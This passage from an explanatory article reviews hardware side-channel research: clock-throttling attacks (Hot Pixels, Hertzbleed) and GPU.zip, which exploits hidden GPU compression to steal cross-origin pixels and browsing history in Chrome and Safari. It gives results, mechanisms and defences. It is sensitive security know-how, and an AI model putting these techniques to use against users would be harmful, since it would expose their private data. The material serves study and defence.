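| Apple M1, MacBook Air | 22.4 | 60.0% | 0.03 |
| Intel Iris Xe, laptop | 22.6 | 77.0% | 0.22 |

By this measure, one reading on the RX 6600 is worth more than twenty on the M1, and it takes about a third of the time. The two MacBooks have no fans and throttle because of heat, so they take longer to settle. Taneja and colleagues put the attack's overall limit at about 0.1 bits per second and think others could improve on it.

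Hot Pixels treats 70 to 90 per cent accuracy as enough to recover the picture. An edge spans many pixels, so it survives unless the attacker misreads nearly all of them, whereas a few errors can make a smooth area look grainy. Accuracy on the M1 and M2 falls below that range.

Errors matter more for text if the attacker reads only a few well-chosen pixels per character. Identifying a hexadecimal character in four readings, as Stone did, would take 32 seconds on the RX 6600. If errors were independent, all four readings would be right about 78 per cent of the time on the RX 6600, 32 per cent on the RTX 3060 and 13 per cent on the M1.

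Spending longer on each pixel helped only a little. The researchers varied the time on the RX 6600 and reported how accuracy changed from an 8-second baseline. If the baseline was 94 per cent, as in the main test, the results were approximately:

| Seconds per pixel | Accuracy | Information per second (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 8 | 94% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.17 |
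| 1.6 | 85% | 0.24 |

If the errors came only from random noise that averages out, lengthening each reading from 8 to 17 seconds should have raised accuracy to nearly 99 per cent. Some of the error must therefore last longer than a single reading, perhaps because the card's temperature drifts. Short readings provide more information per second, so an attacker might do better to scan the whole image quickly several times and combine the scans, though the researchers did not test this.

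Wang and colleagues did considerably better. They read a checkerboard of 48 by 48 pixels on seven Intel and AMD set-ups, taking 0.86 to 3.07 seconds per pixel, with error rates of 0.65 to 9.46 per cent and an average accuracy of about 96 per cent. Their introduction gives the speed as "between 1 and 3 pixels per second", but the results are in seconds per pixel and work out to 0.3 to 1.2 pixels per second. Reading the whole checkerboard would take 33 minutes to two hours, compared with more than five hours at the RX 6600's speed in Hot Pixels.

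The two teams tested different hardware, so the gap does not show that timing the main processor is inherently better. One likely advantage is that the counting loop produces a reading every millisecond, while Hot Pixels gets one per frame. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the attack for each machine, and results varied even on the same chip. On the i7-8700, the attack took 0.86 seconds per pixel under Ubuntu but 2.59 under Windows, where it made seven times as many errors. The team found that the attack's performance depended on how much the clock fluctuated. The clocks on some of its 15-watt laptops jumped between many frequencies, which made the measurements noisier.

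Both attacks can also read colour images. Wang and colleagues confirmed that they could recover the exact value of a pixel's red, green or blue channel by moving the black-white threshold and measuring again. Each measurement halves the range of possible values, so a channel with 256 levels needs eight measurements, and all three channels need 24.

### Browsing history in Safari

Safari does not send a user's cookies to iframes from other sites, so a framed page contains nothing private to steal. Links on the attacker's own page can still reveal which sites the user has visited. Taneja and colleagues made visited links white and unvisited links black, then ran their filters on a single pixel of each link. Safari runs SVG filters on the main processor, so in this case the main processor throttled.

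They tested links to 50 popular sites, half of which they had visited beforehand:

| Device | Accuracy | Visited links read as unvisited | Unvisited links read as visited | Seconds per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 13 | 99.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 183 |
| iPhone 12 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 211 |
| MacBook Air, M2 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 187 |
| MacBook Air, M1 | 88.8% | 15.1% | 8.9% | 270 |

Each reading took about ten times as long as stealing a pixel in Chrome on the same MacBooks, but was much more accurate. Taneja and colleagues suspect that the main processor takes longer because it runs many unrelated programs, which add noise. A single pixel can reveal something sensitive, such as whether someone has visited a particular clinic's website. But checking all 50 links would take two and a half to four hours, and the user would have to leave the page open while it kept the device hot.

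### The unexplained Nvidia result

The browser attack read pixels on the RTX 3060 with 75.4 per cent accuracy, which the explanation does not fully account for. In the looped-kernel tests, this card's clock stayed constant whatever data it processed, so a web page should have had no difference in rendering time to measure.

The card could still have throttled during the browser attack. The browser's filters may have used more power than the test kernels and pushed the card to a limit. The cooling may also have differed, since the researchers used aggressive cooling for the kernel tests but do not say whether they kept it for the browser attack.

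Colour might instead have affected the frame time without changing the GPU's clock. Compression could do this by reducing memory traffic, but an enlarged pixel is equally uniform whether black or white, so both should compress well. Part of the score may also reflect the picture rather than the leak. If one colour filled much more than half of the logo, an attack that usually guessed that colour would score well above 50 per cent.

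The fixed-frequency test could distinguish throttling from the alternatives. The paper's appendix lists the RTX 3060 among the cards tested and explains how the team fixed its clock, but shows GPU results only for the M1 and the RX 6600, so the cause of the Nvidia leak remains unclear.

### Defences and their costs

Restricting access to sensors does not stop timing attacks, because any ordinary program can time a computation with the processor's built-in counter, as Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack*. A defence has to prevent throttling, stop power use from depending on secrets, or keep secrets away from the attacker's filters.

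Better cooling can prevent thermal throttling. Taneja and colleagues expect it to protect devices like the MacBook Air, since the same M1 chip kept a constant clock in computers with fans. It would also make those devices thicker, heavier or noisier. Cooling does not help when power limits the clock speed, as on the RX 6600, and their Intel laptop leaked pixels despite its fan.

A chip running well below its limits can process data that needs more power without slowing its clock. On Intel processors, the simplest way to keep the chip below its limits is to turn off Turbo Boost, which raises the clock above its base frequency. When the Hertzbleed team did this, the clock stayed constant and the leak disappeared. But the i7-9700's base frequency is 3.0 gigahertz, about a quarter below the speed it sustained under heavy load with boost on. On their website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers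 advise against this defence because of the lost performance.

Turning off boost is not a complete fix either. HKCERT's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs* quotes Intel as saying that throttling can leak data whether or not boost is on. Turning off boost helps because a chip at its base frequency normally stays below its power limit, but the chip can still reach a limit that someone has lowered. Liu and colleagues extracted AES keys after reducing the limits to a fraction of their defaults, which requires administrator rights.

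A newer Intel processor setting keeps the number of cycles an instruction takes independent of the data. Wang and colleagues tried it in their cryptography experiments, but the leak remained because it comes from how long each cycle lasts.

Cryptographers can try to keep a chip's power use from revealing a secret. Masking combines the secret with random numbers so that the values the chip handles do not depend directly on it. HotHardware's *Hertzbleed Boost Clock Snooping Security Flaw Steals Crypto Keys* quotes AMD's advice to use masking, hiding or frequent key changes. Intel's developer guide for its cryptography library describes adding random noise to AES operations. Cloudflare and Microsoft stopped the SIKE attack more simply, by rejecting malformed messages before using the key. That check slowed the decryption step by 5 per cent in Cloudflare's library and 11 per cent in Microsoft's.

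These methods are harder to apply to pixels because a browser cannot reject a white pixel as malformed, and masking would add work for every pixel in every frame. Wang and colleagues list filters that resist power leakage as one option but do not propose a design.

Both teams see more promise in changing what browsers allow. Withholding cookies from framed sites, as Safari does, keeps private content out of the frame, but it can break embedded services that need the user to be logged in. It also doesn't stop the history attack, as the Safari results show. Taneja and colleagues suggest barring SVG filters from both iframes and links, which would stop both attacks. This would require a change to the web standard and remove visual effects from legitimate pages, an objection Firefox's developers had raised a decade earlier.

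Chip makers left the problem to software. Intel said in its security advisory that all its processors were affected. It rated the flaw medium severity and offered guidance to cryptographic developers. According to the Hertzbleed website, neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors' microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer can update after sale. Red Hat, which publishes a version of Linux, told customers that the vulnerability was in the processors themselves and that the operating system had no fix for it.

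Wang and colleagues reported the Hertzbleed pixel attack to Google in November 2022. Taneja and colleagues reported Hot Pixels to Google, Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Intel in March 2023, and all six companies acknowledged the findings. On 22 May 2023, Chrome's developers were still deciding whether and how to respond to the Hertzbleed attack. In the meantime, the Hertzbleed team advised site owners to block framing with X-Frame-Options and described the risk as limited because most web pages are not vulnerable.

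## GPU.zip: the hidden compression in Intel and AMD graphics chips

Hot Pixels and the Hertzbleed pixel attack only work when a chip has reached a power or temperature limit. GPU.zip works at a constant clock speed because it exploits how much data the GPU moves. Many GPUs compress images on the way to and from memory, and some images shrink more than others. In *GPU.zip*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed that integrated GPUs from Intel and AMD compress data even when software doesn't request it. They worked out the secret algorithms and used the differences in memory traffic to steal pixels in Chrome.

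### Why GPUs compress images

A GPU often draws a frame in several passes. It writes an intermediate image, called a texture, to memory, then reads it back, changes it and writes the result. A texture of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels takes 36 million bytes at four bytes per pixel, so a few passes can leave the GPU's arithmetic units waiting for memory. If the GPU compresses the texture, the same memory can deliver more pixels per second.

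A GPU has to read any part of an image without unpacking the rest, so general-purpose compression, such as the method behind zip files, doesn't suit this job. Game developers have long used texture formats that compress every small block to the same size. BC7, for example, stores each block of 4 by 4 pixels in 16 bytes instead of 64. To guarantee that size, the format has to discard some detail. A developer can accept this loss for selected artwork, but a GPU that compressed every image this way would add new errors with each pass.

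Automatic compression therefore has to be lossless, so that the GPU can recover every pixel exactly. No lossless method can shrink every possible image, so the GPU reserves the full uncompressed space for each texture and leaves part of it unused where the data compresses well. A small metadata table records which blocks are compressed. The table adds slightly to the memory each texture takes up, but compression saves bandwidth because the GPU reads and writes fewer cache lines.

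AMD, Apple, Arm, Imagination, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm have all publicly described such features but keep the algorithms secret. Wang and colleagues call the technique software-transparent compression, because the hardware applies it on its own. Chip makers can therefore improve the compression with each new GPU without asking the developers of drivers, browsers and games to change much.

### Compression leaks that software could stop

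Cryptographers had known for two decades that compression can leak secrets. In a mailing-list post, *Compression side channel*, Kelsey (2001) pointed out that the size of a compressed message reveals something about its contents, even if the sender then encrypts it. Many compressors replace a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier appearance, so if an attacker can add text to a message containing a secret, the message compresses to a smaller size when the added text matches part of the secret. Kelsey tried this on random PINs of 16 and 32 digits, using a few thousand chosen texts. The correct PIN was among his program's top 20 guesses 60 to 70 per cent of the time. He published a full paper in 2002.

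Ten years later, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used the idea against web traffic in an attack called CRIME. They inserted guesses into a browser's encrypted requests, which also carried the user's login cookie, and measured the size of each request. The attack relied on compression in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Few people used TLS compression, and turning it off stopped the attack. According to Encryption Consulting's *What Are Compression Side-Channel Attacks?*, TLS 1.3 removed the feature.

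Gluck, Harris and Prado (2013), in *BREACH*, then attacked the server's responses, which many websites compress separately from TLS. One target was Microsoft's Outlook Web Access. Its pages contained a secret token after the text "canary=", and they also repeated part of the address that the browser had requested. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker makes the victim's browser request an address that contains "canary=" followed by a guess at the token's first character.
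2. If the guess is right, the response contains a longer repeated string and usually compresses to a smaller size.
3. The attacker measures the encrypted response, keeps the best guess and moves on to the next character.

This recovered the whole token about 95 per cent of the time, often in under 30 seconds.

A website can stop BREACH by turning off compression, but its pages may then load much more slowly. Adding a random amount of padding helps little, because the attacker can repeat each request and average the sizes. Masking the secret works better. For every response, the server picks a new random string P and sends P and P ⊕ S, where S is the secret and ⊕ flips the bits of S where P has a one. The browser can still recover S, but the masked secret is different each time, so the attacker has no fixed string to guess. Alawatugoda, Stebila and Boyd (2014) report that the general advice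 after CRIME and BREACH was nevertheless to disable compression. Disabling compression and masking secrets both require the programmer to know that the compression is there.

### Early warnings about compression in hardware

Chip designers have also proposed compressing data inside the processor to fit more into its caches. *Safecracker* (Tsai, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) gave the first security analysis of such designs. In its simplest example, a program stores a secret key in the same cache line as a number supplied by the attacker, and the cache saves space by removing duplicate bytes. The attacker tries different numbers until the line gets shorter, which means the number matches a byte of the key. In simulations of a more realistic compressed cache, the researchers recovered a key in under 10 milliseconds.

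Constant-time code can't prevent this, because the size of a compressed line depends on the stored data. Tsai and colleagues mentioned that Nvidia and AMD GPUs already compressed image data in hardware, but they analyzed only processor caches, whose designers they hoped to warn in time.

In *Opening Pandora's Box*, Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues (2021) examined seven kinds of optimisation from the research literature and found that all of them could undermine constant-time code. One was register-file compression, in which a processor avoids storing the same value twice in its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. This could leak a value that a program holds but never computes with. The researchers knew of no effort at the time to build it.

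GPU.zip found a leak from this family in products that people already owned. Christopher Fletcher, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, co-wrote all three papers, so the discovery was probably not an accident.

### Four patterns on four chips

To test whether GPUs compress textures unasked, Wang and colleagues drew four patterns on three Intel chips and one AMD chip, all with integrated GPUs:

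- **Black:** every pixel is black.
- **Gradient:** the greys get lighter from left to right, then start again from black. Every row is the same.
- **Skewed gradient:** the same idea, but each row is shifted relative to the one above.
- **Random:** each pixel has a pseudorandom colour.

For every frame, the GPU wrote the pattern to a texture of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels and read it back, 20 times over. The program was written in constant-time style and never requested a compressed format. The researchers ran each pattern for 400 seconds and used the chips' own counters to measure how much data moved to and from DRAM. These are the averages per frame:

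| Chip | Black (MB) | Gradient (MB) | Skewed gradient (MB) | Random (MB) | Frame time, black / random (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-8700 | 524.5 | 563.1 | 1,050.6 | 1,063.0 | 70.5 / 78.1 |
| Intel i5-1135G7 | 451.0 | 452.8 | 453.7 | 893.0 | 27.6 / 29.4 |
| Intel i7-12700K | 491.0 | 493.7 | 490.7 | 787.3 | 46.3 / 47.4 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 4800U (Vega 8 GPU) | 9.1 | 314.0 | 526.4 | 1,214.2 | 27.9 / 37.4 |

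Without compression or caching, 20 writes and 20 reads would move 1,373 megabytes. Every result is below that, perhaps because the caches handled some of the traffic. But caching alone should save about the same amount for every pattern, so it probably doesn't explain why the random pattern moved twice as much data as black on the i7-8700 and over 130 times as much on the AMD chip.

The team recorded the GPU's clock speed in every experiment to rule out throttling as the cause of the differences. Throttling would be a poor explanation for the traffic figures anyway, because a slower clock increases the time it takes to draw a frame without halving the number of bytes needed.

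The skewed gradient shows that the chips use different compression algorithms. Drawing it moved about as much data as drawing random noise on the i7-8700, no more than drawing plain black on the two newer Intel chips, and an amount in between on the AMD chip.

### Finding the compressor

Memory counters can't show which component compresses the data. To find out, Wang and colleagues followed a texture through the graphics software on Linux. Linux programs usually draw through Mesa, an open-source graphics library that passes work to a driver in the operating system's kernel.

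On Intel chips, Mesa set up two buffers for the texture, one holding the ordinary pixel values and the other holding only zeros. It then sent a command to the GPU, which filled the second buffer with compressed data without further work by the main processor. The researchers could read that buffer directly. For the plain gradient on an eighth-generation chip, the GPU had used only 64 of the first 128 bytes, and they bore no obvious relation to the original pixels. For the skewed gradient, all 128 bytes held ordinary pixel values.

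AMD's compressed textures were harder to access because neither Mesa nor the kernel provided a way to read them. The team wrote a kernel module to force access and found that the GPU did the compression on AMD too.

Software still plays some part in this "software-transparent" compression. Mesa reserves space for the metadata, and its developers had already worked out what Intel's metadata codes mean. Intel's GPUs also compress textures stored in the tile-Y memory layout but not in the tile-X layout, so graphics software could avoid compression by choosing tile-X. Wang and colleagues consider this workaround too fragile to rely on, because a new chip or a microcode update could start compressing tile-X as well.

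Once the researchers could read the compressed data, they fed the GPU pixels of their choice and watched how the bytes changed. From this they worked out Intel's compression methods, then wrote and tested decompressors. This is much stronger evidence than the traffic measurements because the researchers observed the compressed data directly and could explain which patterns shrink.

### Intel's eighth-generation algorithm

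The i7-8700 belongs to Intel's eighth generation of Core processors, and the ninth and tenth generations use the same method. The GPU divides a texture into windows 8 pixels wide and 4 pixels high. Each pixel has four one-byte channels: red, green, blue and alpha, which stands for opacity. A window's 32 pixels therefore take 128 bytes, or two cache lines of 64 bytes. The GPU tries to fit them into one:

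1. For each channel, it finds the smallest of the 32 values.
2. It subtracts this minimum from every value in the channel, leaving 32 differences.
3. It counts the bits needed to write the largest difference in binary. If all the values are equal, the count is 0.
4. It adds the counts for the four channels. If the total is 14 or less, it stores the window in one line. Otherwise it stores the original pixels in two.

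The limit of 14 bits per pixel comes from the size of a cache line, which is 512 bits. A header takes up 48 of these: 32 for the four minimums, 12 for the four bit counts and 4 to mark channels in which every value is the same. That leaves 464 bits for 32 pixels, or 14.5 each, which the GPU rounds down.

The paper's formula for the bit count in step 3 rounds up the base-2 logarithm of the largest difference, which gives one bit too few when that difference is a power of two. For example, the logarithm of 8 is 3, but 8 is 1000 in binary and takes 4 bits.

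Three windows from the test patterns show how the rule works. Alpha is constant in all of them, so it needs no bits:

| Window | Largest difference in each colour | Bits per pixel | Lines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Eight neighbouring greys, 0 to 7, in every row | 7 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 1 |
| Skewed gradient, first window | at least 144 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 2 |

Grey has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so the GPU stores the same difference three times. The memory dump of the plain gradient matches the second row. Its header lists a minimum of 0 and a count of 3 bits for each colour, and marks alpha as constant.

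A grey window only fits if its lightest and darkest shades are at most 15 apart. In the skewed gradient, the left half of the first window holds greys 0 to 3 in one row and 141 to 144, 131 to 134 and 121 to 124 in the others, which is far too wide a range. Even where the pattern doesn't jump from light grey to black, each row is ten shades away from the next, so a window spans 38 shades. That takes 6 bits in each colour, or 18 in total, which is still too many.

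The rule may also help explain why the plain gradient moved about 7 per cent more data than black on the i7-8700. If the test used the 150-shade gradient that Wang and colleagues describe for their tracing program, about 4 per cent of the windows contained the jump back to black and failed to compress, which would account for roughly half of the extra traffic.

This chip either compresses a window to exactly one line or leaves it uncompressed. A window of solid black, solid white or eight greys takes one line in each case, because the GPU pads every compressed pixel to 14 bits. An observer can therefore use the total traffic to estimate how many windows compressed, but not which colours they contained. To learn the colour of a hidden pixel, an attacker has to turn that colour into a difference between smooth and noisy data, as the Chrome attack does.

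### What the eleventh generation added

The i5-1135G7, an eleventh-generation chip, starts from the same idea of a minimum and differences. Its main improvement is to remove the repetition between colours. Before compressing, the GPU can convert red, green and blue (R, G, B) into three other numbers:

B, Co = R − B, and Cg = G − ⌊(R + B) / 2⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. For any grey, R, G and B are equal, so Co and Cg are both zero. The GPU then stores the differences between greys once instead of three times. The first window of the skewed gradient needs 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 bits per pixel, within the limit of 14. This is why the i5-1135G7 compressed the skewed gradient and the i7-8700 did not. Random colours still don't compress, because their red, green and blue values vary independently.

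The newer algorithm can also exploit uniform blocks, in which all 2 by 2 pixels are identical. A window contains eight 2 by 2 blocks. If four of them are uniform, the GPU stores one difference for each of those and four for each of the others, 20 in total instead of 32. The header has grown to 53 bits, but each stored pixel can now have up to 22 bits.

Finally, the GPU can compress a whole window to 32 bytes if its pixels need at most 6 bits each, or compress either half of a window separately from 64 bytes to 32. Wang and colleagues couldn't see the benefit of filling only half a cache line, and their measurements don't show one. A black window can be compressed to 32 bytes, a quarter of its original size, but on this chip the black pattern still produced about half as much memory traffic as the random one, perhaps because the memory system moves whole cache lines even when they are only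 half full.

### How AMD packs its subtiles

AMD's method has more possible outcomes, which fits the four distinct traffic levels in the test. The Vega 8 GPU works on tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, each of which takes four cache lines. It divides each tile into four subtiles, 8 pixels wide and 2 high, and compresses them separately.

Like the newer Intel chips, AMD's GPU first converts the colours so that greys don't repeat the same information. It keeps green and replaces red and blue with R − G and B − G. It then stores most values as the difference from a neighbouring pixel, whereas Intel uses the difference from the window's minimum. In a smooth gradient, neighbouring pixels have similar values even if the two ends differ widely, so the differences stay small.

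A compressed subtile can take anything from 2 to 74 bytes. The GPU puts as many consecutive subtiles as it can into one 64-byte line, as these made-up sizes show:

- If each subtile shrinks to 15 bytes, all four take 60 bytes and fit into one line. The GPU moves a quarter of the original data.
- If each takes 20 bytes, four would need 80. The GPU packs the first three into one line and stores the fourth uncompressed in another, so it moves half of the data.
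- If each takes 40 bytes, no two fit together. The GPU stores all four uncompressed and saves nothing.

Each tile has one byte of metadata that records its arrangement. The dumps from the test patterns match the traffic measurements. In the part of the plain gradient that the paper shows, every tile fits into one line. In the skewed gradient, some tiles take one line and others take two.

Two special codes mark a tile as entirely black or as a single other colour. They probably explain why the black pattern moved only 9.1 megabytes per frame, because the GPU can skip the pixel data and read only the metadata. Reading the texture's metadata forty times would move about 5 megabytes. Intel's compression, by contrast, still moves a full line for every black window.

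### How an observer can detect it

Ordinary programs usually can't read the DRAM counters that the researchers used, so compression only becomes a practical leak if it also affects something those programs can measure. Wang and colleagues found two such effects on the i7-8700.

One is the time it takes to draw a frame. As a rough model, if the GPU needs time C for its calculations and has to move D bytes over a memory connection with bandwidth W, the frame takes

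t ≈ max(C, D / W)

Compression reduces D. This shortens the frame only if D / W is larger than C, that is, if memory is the bottleneck.

The team tested this by splitting the writing and reading into separate programs. The reading program did little calculation and used all the bandwidth available to the GPU. Its frames took almost twice as long with incompressible patterns as with compressible ones, in line with the doubling of traffic. The writing program had to calculate the patterns, so the GPU's arithmetic units limited its speed. Its traffic also doubled, but its frame time didn't change.

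The researchers then ran other programs on the main processor that only copied memory. When enough of these programs competed for bandwidth, the writing program also took longer on incompressible patterns than on compressible ones, and the gap grew as the researchers added more. An attacker whose graphics work doesn't saturate the memory might therefore be able to create the bottleneck by copying memory on the main processor.

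In the original test, which both wrote and read data, the time differences were much smaller than the traffic differences. On the i7-12700K, the random pattern moved 60 per cent more data than black but took only about 2 per cent longer. On the AMD chip, it took 34 per cent longer. The strength of the timing signal depends on a computer's spare bandwidth as well as its compression algorithm.

The other effect is on the last-level cache, which the i7-8700's GPU shares with the main processor. This cache holds 12 megabytes. The GPU compresses a texture before the data reaches the cache, and the data stays compressed there, so a smooth texture takes up less room than a noisy one. A program on the main processor can detect the difference without timing the GPU:

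1. It fills the cache by repeatedly reading a 12-megabyte buffer of its own.
2. The GPU draws a texture, which pushes some of the buffer out of the cache.
3. The program reads, or "walks", through the buffer again and times how long it takes.

Reading the buffer takes 6 milliseconds if all of it is still in the cache and 14 milliseconds if the GPU has pushed all of it out. The program reads the buffer in a scrambled but fixed order, because the processor would otherwise predict the next address and fetch the data early, which would hide the delay.

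Wang and colleagues repeated this with textures of different sizes, taking 2,000 measurements for each. For incompressible patterns, the walk slowed as the texture grew to 12 megabytes, then levelled off because the texture had filled the cache. For compressible patterns, it levelled off at 24 megabytes, as expected if compression halves the space the data takes up. The difference in walk time between the two kinds of pattern was largest at 12 megabytes, so an attacker who knows the cache size can choose the texture size that gives the clearest signal.

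This method doesn't need a memory bottleneck, but it requires the GPU's data to displace the attacker's from a cache. On Apple's M1, Wang and colleagues had to rely on rendering time. *EXAM* (2025) later found a way to monitor the system-level cache on Apple's M-series chips. The amount of cache the GPU filled revealed whether a filter was processing a black or a white pixel.

### Evidence for other chips

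Wang and colleagues fully worked out the compression in Intel's eighth- to eleventh-generation integrated GPUs and described the format used by one AMD design, the Vega 8. A later Intel chip, the i7-12700K, responded to the four patterns like the eleventh generation, but they don't list it among the chips whose algorithm they recovered.

The evidence for other makers is weaker. Wang and colleagues found in preliminary measurements that memory traffic varied with the colour of the target pixel on the Arm GPU in Google's Pixel 6 phone and on Nvidia's discrete cards. Compression would produce this variation, but they did not extract the compressed data or identify the algorithm. They tested the Nvidia cards with graphics, not with the arrays of numbers that AI models process on data-centre GPUs.

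The attack's website, *GPU.zip*, also lists Qualcomm among the makers whose GPUs the team tested and reports at least preliminary evidence for each maker. The paper cites Qualcomm's description of its compression but includes no measurements from a Qualcomm chip.

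## GPU.zip: stealing pixels in Chrome

An enlarged pixel compresses equally well whether it is black or white, so an attacker needs a filter that leaves one colour smooth and makes the other noisy to read the pixel through compression. Wang and colleagues built such a filter in Chrome from two standard SVG filters, then detected its effect through frame times and the processor's cache.

### From a colour to a noisy image

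After enlarging a black or white pixel to 2,000 by 2,000 in the usual way, the page applies a stack of filters:

1. The feTurbulence filter generates an image of noise of the same size. The noise looks random but is identical every time.
2. The feBlend filter, in its multiply mode, multiplies the noise by the enlarged pixel, point by point. Black counts as 0 and white as 1, so a black pixel gives a black image and a white pixel leaves the noise intact.
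3. The feBlend filter multiplies the result by the noise again, and repeats this for as many layers as the attacker wants.

If p is the pixel's value and n is the noise, the layers are

x₁ = n · p, and then xᵢ = n · xᵢ₋₁

When p is 0, every layer is black and compresses. When p is 1, the layers contain noise and don't.

The GPU writes each layer to memory and reads it back to calculate the next one. An uncompressed layer takes 16 megabytes. On a chip that compresses black to half its size, each black layer saves about 8 megabytes when the GPU writes it and another 8 when the GPU reads it. Twenty black layers save about 320 megabytes of memory traffic per frame.

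Multiplying noise by itself makes it darker, because every value is between 0 and 1, and a dark enough image should compress too. The paper doesn't address this. In its tests on the i7-8700, white still produced about twice the memory traffic of black, so enough layers must have stayed noisy.

For those tests, the team built a special version of Chrome that exposed the processor's cycle counter, so they could match the memory traffic to individual frames. They also attached a debugger to the Chrome process that controls the GPU and extracted the layers. The GPU had compressed the black layers but not the noisy ones, which links the difference in traffic to compression.

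### Why constant-time filters don't help

Browser makers had rewritten their filters so that the running time would not depend on the pixels' colour, but GPU.zip works even if they did this perfectly. To multiply two images, the GPU reads two values, multiplies them and writes the result, whatever the values are. The leak comes from the compression that the GPU applies afterwards, as the result goes to memory.

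In the earlier texture tests on the i7-8700, smooth and noisy patterns used the same number of memory pages, the 4-kilobyte blocks in which the computer allocates memory. Only the number of cache lines that the GPU moved within each page differed. Programmers have little control over this difference, because constant-time code fixes which addresses a program uses but not how many bytes the hardware moves for them. A rewritten filter would be safe only if its output compressed equally well for every input, and few useful visual effects could guarantee that.

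### Results on nine devices

The attacking page can detect the extra traffic in two ways. One is to time the frames, as in earlier attacks. The filters did not use all the memory bandwidth available to the i7-8700's GPU, but the extra traffic for a white pixel still slowed them measurably.

The other is the cache walk, which takes less time after black layers because they push less of the script's data out of the last-level cache. For this, the researchers enlarged the pixel to match the size of the cache, which is 12 megabytes on the i7-8700, or a square about 1,770 pixels a side. They also used enough layers to keep the GPU busy for longer than the interval between frames, because other programs could disturb the cache while the GPU was idle.

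The team tested both methods on ordinary releases of Chrome, using only the timers available to any web page. The target was a checkerboard of 48 by 48 pixels. After calibration, the attack measured each hidden pixel repeatedly, discarded the highest and lowest 5 per cent of measurements, and compared the average of the rest with the threshold. The team adjusted the size of the enlarged pixel, the number of layers and the time per pixel for each device.

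| Device | Frame time: pixels per second | Frame time: accuracy | Cache walk: pixels per second | Cache walk: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-8700, desktop | 2.0 | 99.6% | 2.0 | 98.3% |
| Intel i7-12700K, desktop | 0.5 | 93.8% | 2.7 | 96.2% |
| Intel i7-10610U, laptop | 1.0 | 98.3% | 0.5 | 94.3% |
| Intel i7-10510U, laptop | 1.2 | 95.6% | 1.4 | 96.9% |
| AMD Ryzen 7 4800U | 6.2 | 93.4% | 2.1 | 97.5% |
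| Nvidia RTX 2080 Super, desktop | 0.5 | 99.6% | – | – |
| Nvidia RTX 3060, laptop | 0.5 | 96.9% | – | – |
| Apple M1, Mac mini | 0.2 | 96.8% | – | – |
| Google Pixel 6 phone (Arm GPU) | 0.2 | 68.6% | – | – |

The Ryzen chip leaked fastest, which fits its more aggressive compression. The i7-12700K has a powerful memory controller, so extra traffic barely delays its frames, and the cache walk read pixels five times as fast as frame timing did. The two Intel laptops have the same GPU model, but the cache walk was slower than frame timing on one and faster on the other. The laptops ran different operating systems, and the team tuned the attack separately for each, so the speeds in the table reflect tuning as well as hardware.

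Accuracy was above 90 per cent on every device except the phone, where it was 68.6 per cent. By the formula used for Hot Pixels, a reading with that accuracy provides about 0.1 bits, so the phone leaked roughly 0.02 bits per second. The same formula gives about 4 bits per second for the Ryzen chip.

The attack also worked on the two discrete Nvidia cards, which surprised the researchers. These cards don't share a cache with the main processor, but a page can still measure how long they take to render a frame.

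Frame times alone don't prove that compression is responsible on every device, because a noisy image can also make a chip throttle, as in the clock-speed attacks. The evidence for compression as the cause is strongest on the Intel and AMD chips, where the researchers read the compressed data, and only preliminary on the Nvidia cards and the phone.

For the M1, *EXAM* later added evidence that doesn't depend on frame times. A program on the M1's main processor loads data into that processor's own caches first, so simply reading through a buffer doesn't reliably fill the cache it shares with the GPU. *EXAM* solved this by changing the order in which the program reads the buffer. The resulting attack stole pixels even when black and white took equally long to draw, and it still worked after Apple fixed related vulnerabilities.

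### Stealing a Wikipedia username

Wikipedia shows a logged-in user's name in the top corner of every page and allowed other sites to embed its pages in frames. Wang and colleagues used this to identify a visitor to the attacking page. They kept several browser windows open, one playing a YouTube video.

On the Ryzen 7 4800U, the attack took 30 minutes to recover the username, with 97.0 per cent of the pixels correct. On the i7-8700, it took 215 minutes, with 98.3 per cent correct. Most of such an image is plain background, so these percentages slightly overstate how well the attack recovers the text, though a reader can ignore scattered errors.

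The Intel chip took about three times as long as the AMD chip on the checkerboard, but seven times as long here. If both runs here copied the same area, at least one must have used different settings from the checkerboard test.

The researchers call the attack unoptimised. They copied the picture pixel by pixel, but Stone's method of identifying each character from a few well-chosen pixels would need far fewer readings.

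### Comparison with the clock-speed attacks

GPU.zip read 0.2 to 6.2 pixels per second, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for the Hertzbleed pixel attack and 0.04 to 0.12 for Hot Pixels, the two attacks that exploit clock speed. Wang and colleagues describe GPU.zip as much faster than both. This is true of its best result, but its range overlaps with that of the Hertzbleed attack.

Results on the same or similar hardware give a fairer comparison. On the i7-8700 under Ubuntu, GPU.zip was about 1.7 times as fast as the Hertzbleed attack. It was more than four times as fast as Hot Pixels and much more accurate, with GPU.zip tested on a laptop RTX 3060 and an M1 Mac mini, and Hot Pixels on a desktop RTX 3060 and an M1 MacBook Air.

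The Mac mini result also helps separate the two mechanisms. The Hot Pixels team found no timing difference between black and white on that well-cooled computer, but GPU.zip did, so better cooling does not protect a computer from the GPU.zip attack.

GPU.zip should also work better than the clock-speed attacks when the computer is busy with other tasks. Anything else that draws power can disturb the clock-speed attacks, whereas programs that compete for memory bandwidth can even help GPU.zip by widening the gap between smooth and noisy images. The Wikipedia test, which Wang and colleagues present as proof of robustness, covered two computers and one kind of background load, and they didn't run the older attacks under the same conditions.

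### Which users the attack can reach

The security company Kaspersky (2023) admired the attack's elegance but called it "completely impractical" in its current form. A victim has to stay on the malicious page for half an hour or more, and the browser has to meet three conditions, which Wang and colleagues list on their website:

1. It sends the user's cookies to sites in iframes.
2. It lets a page apply SVG filters to those iframes.
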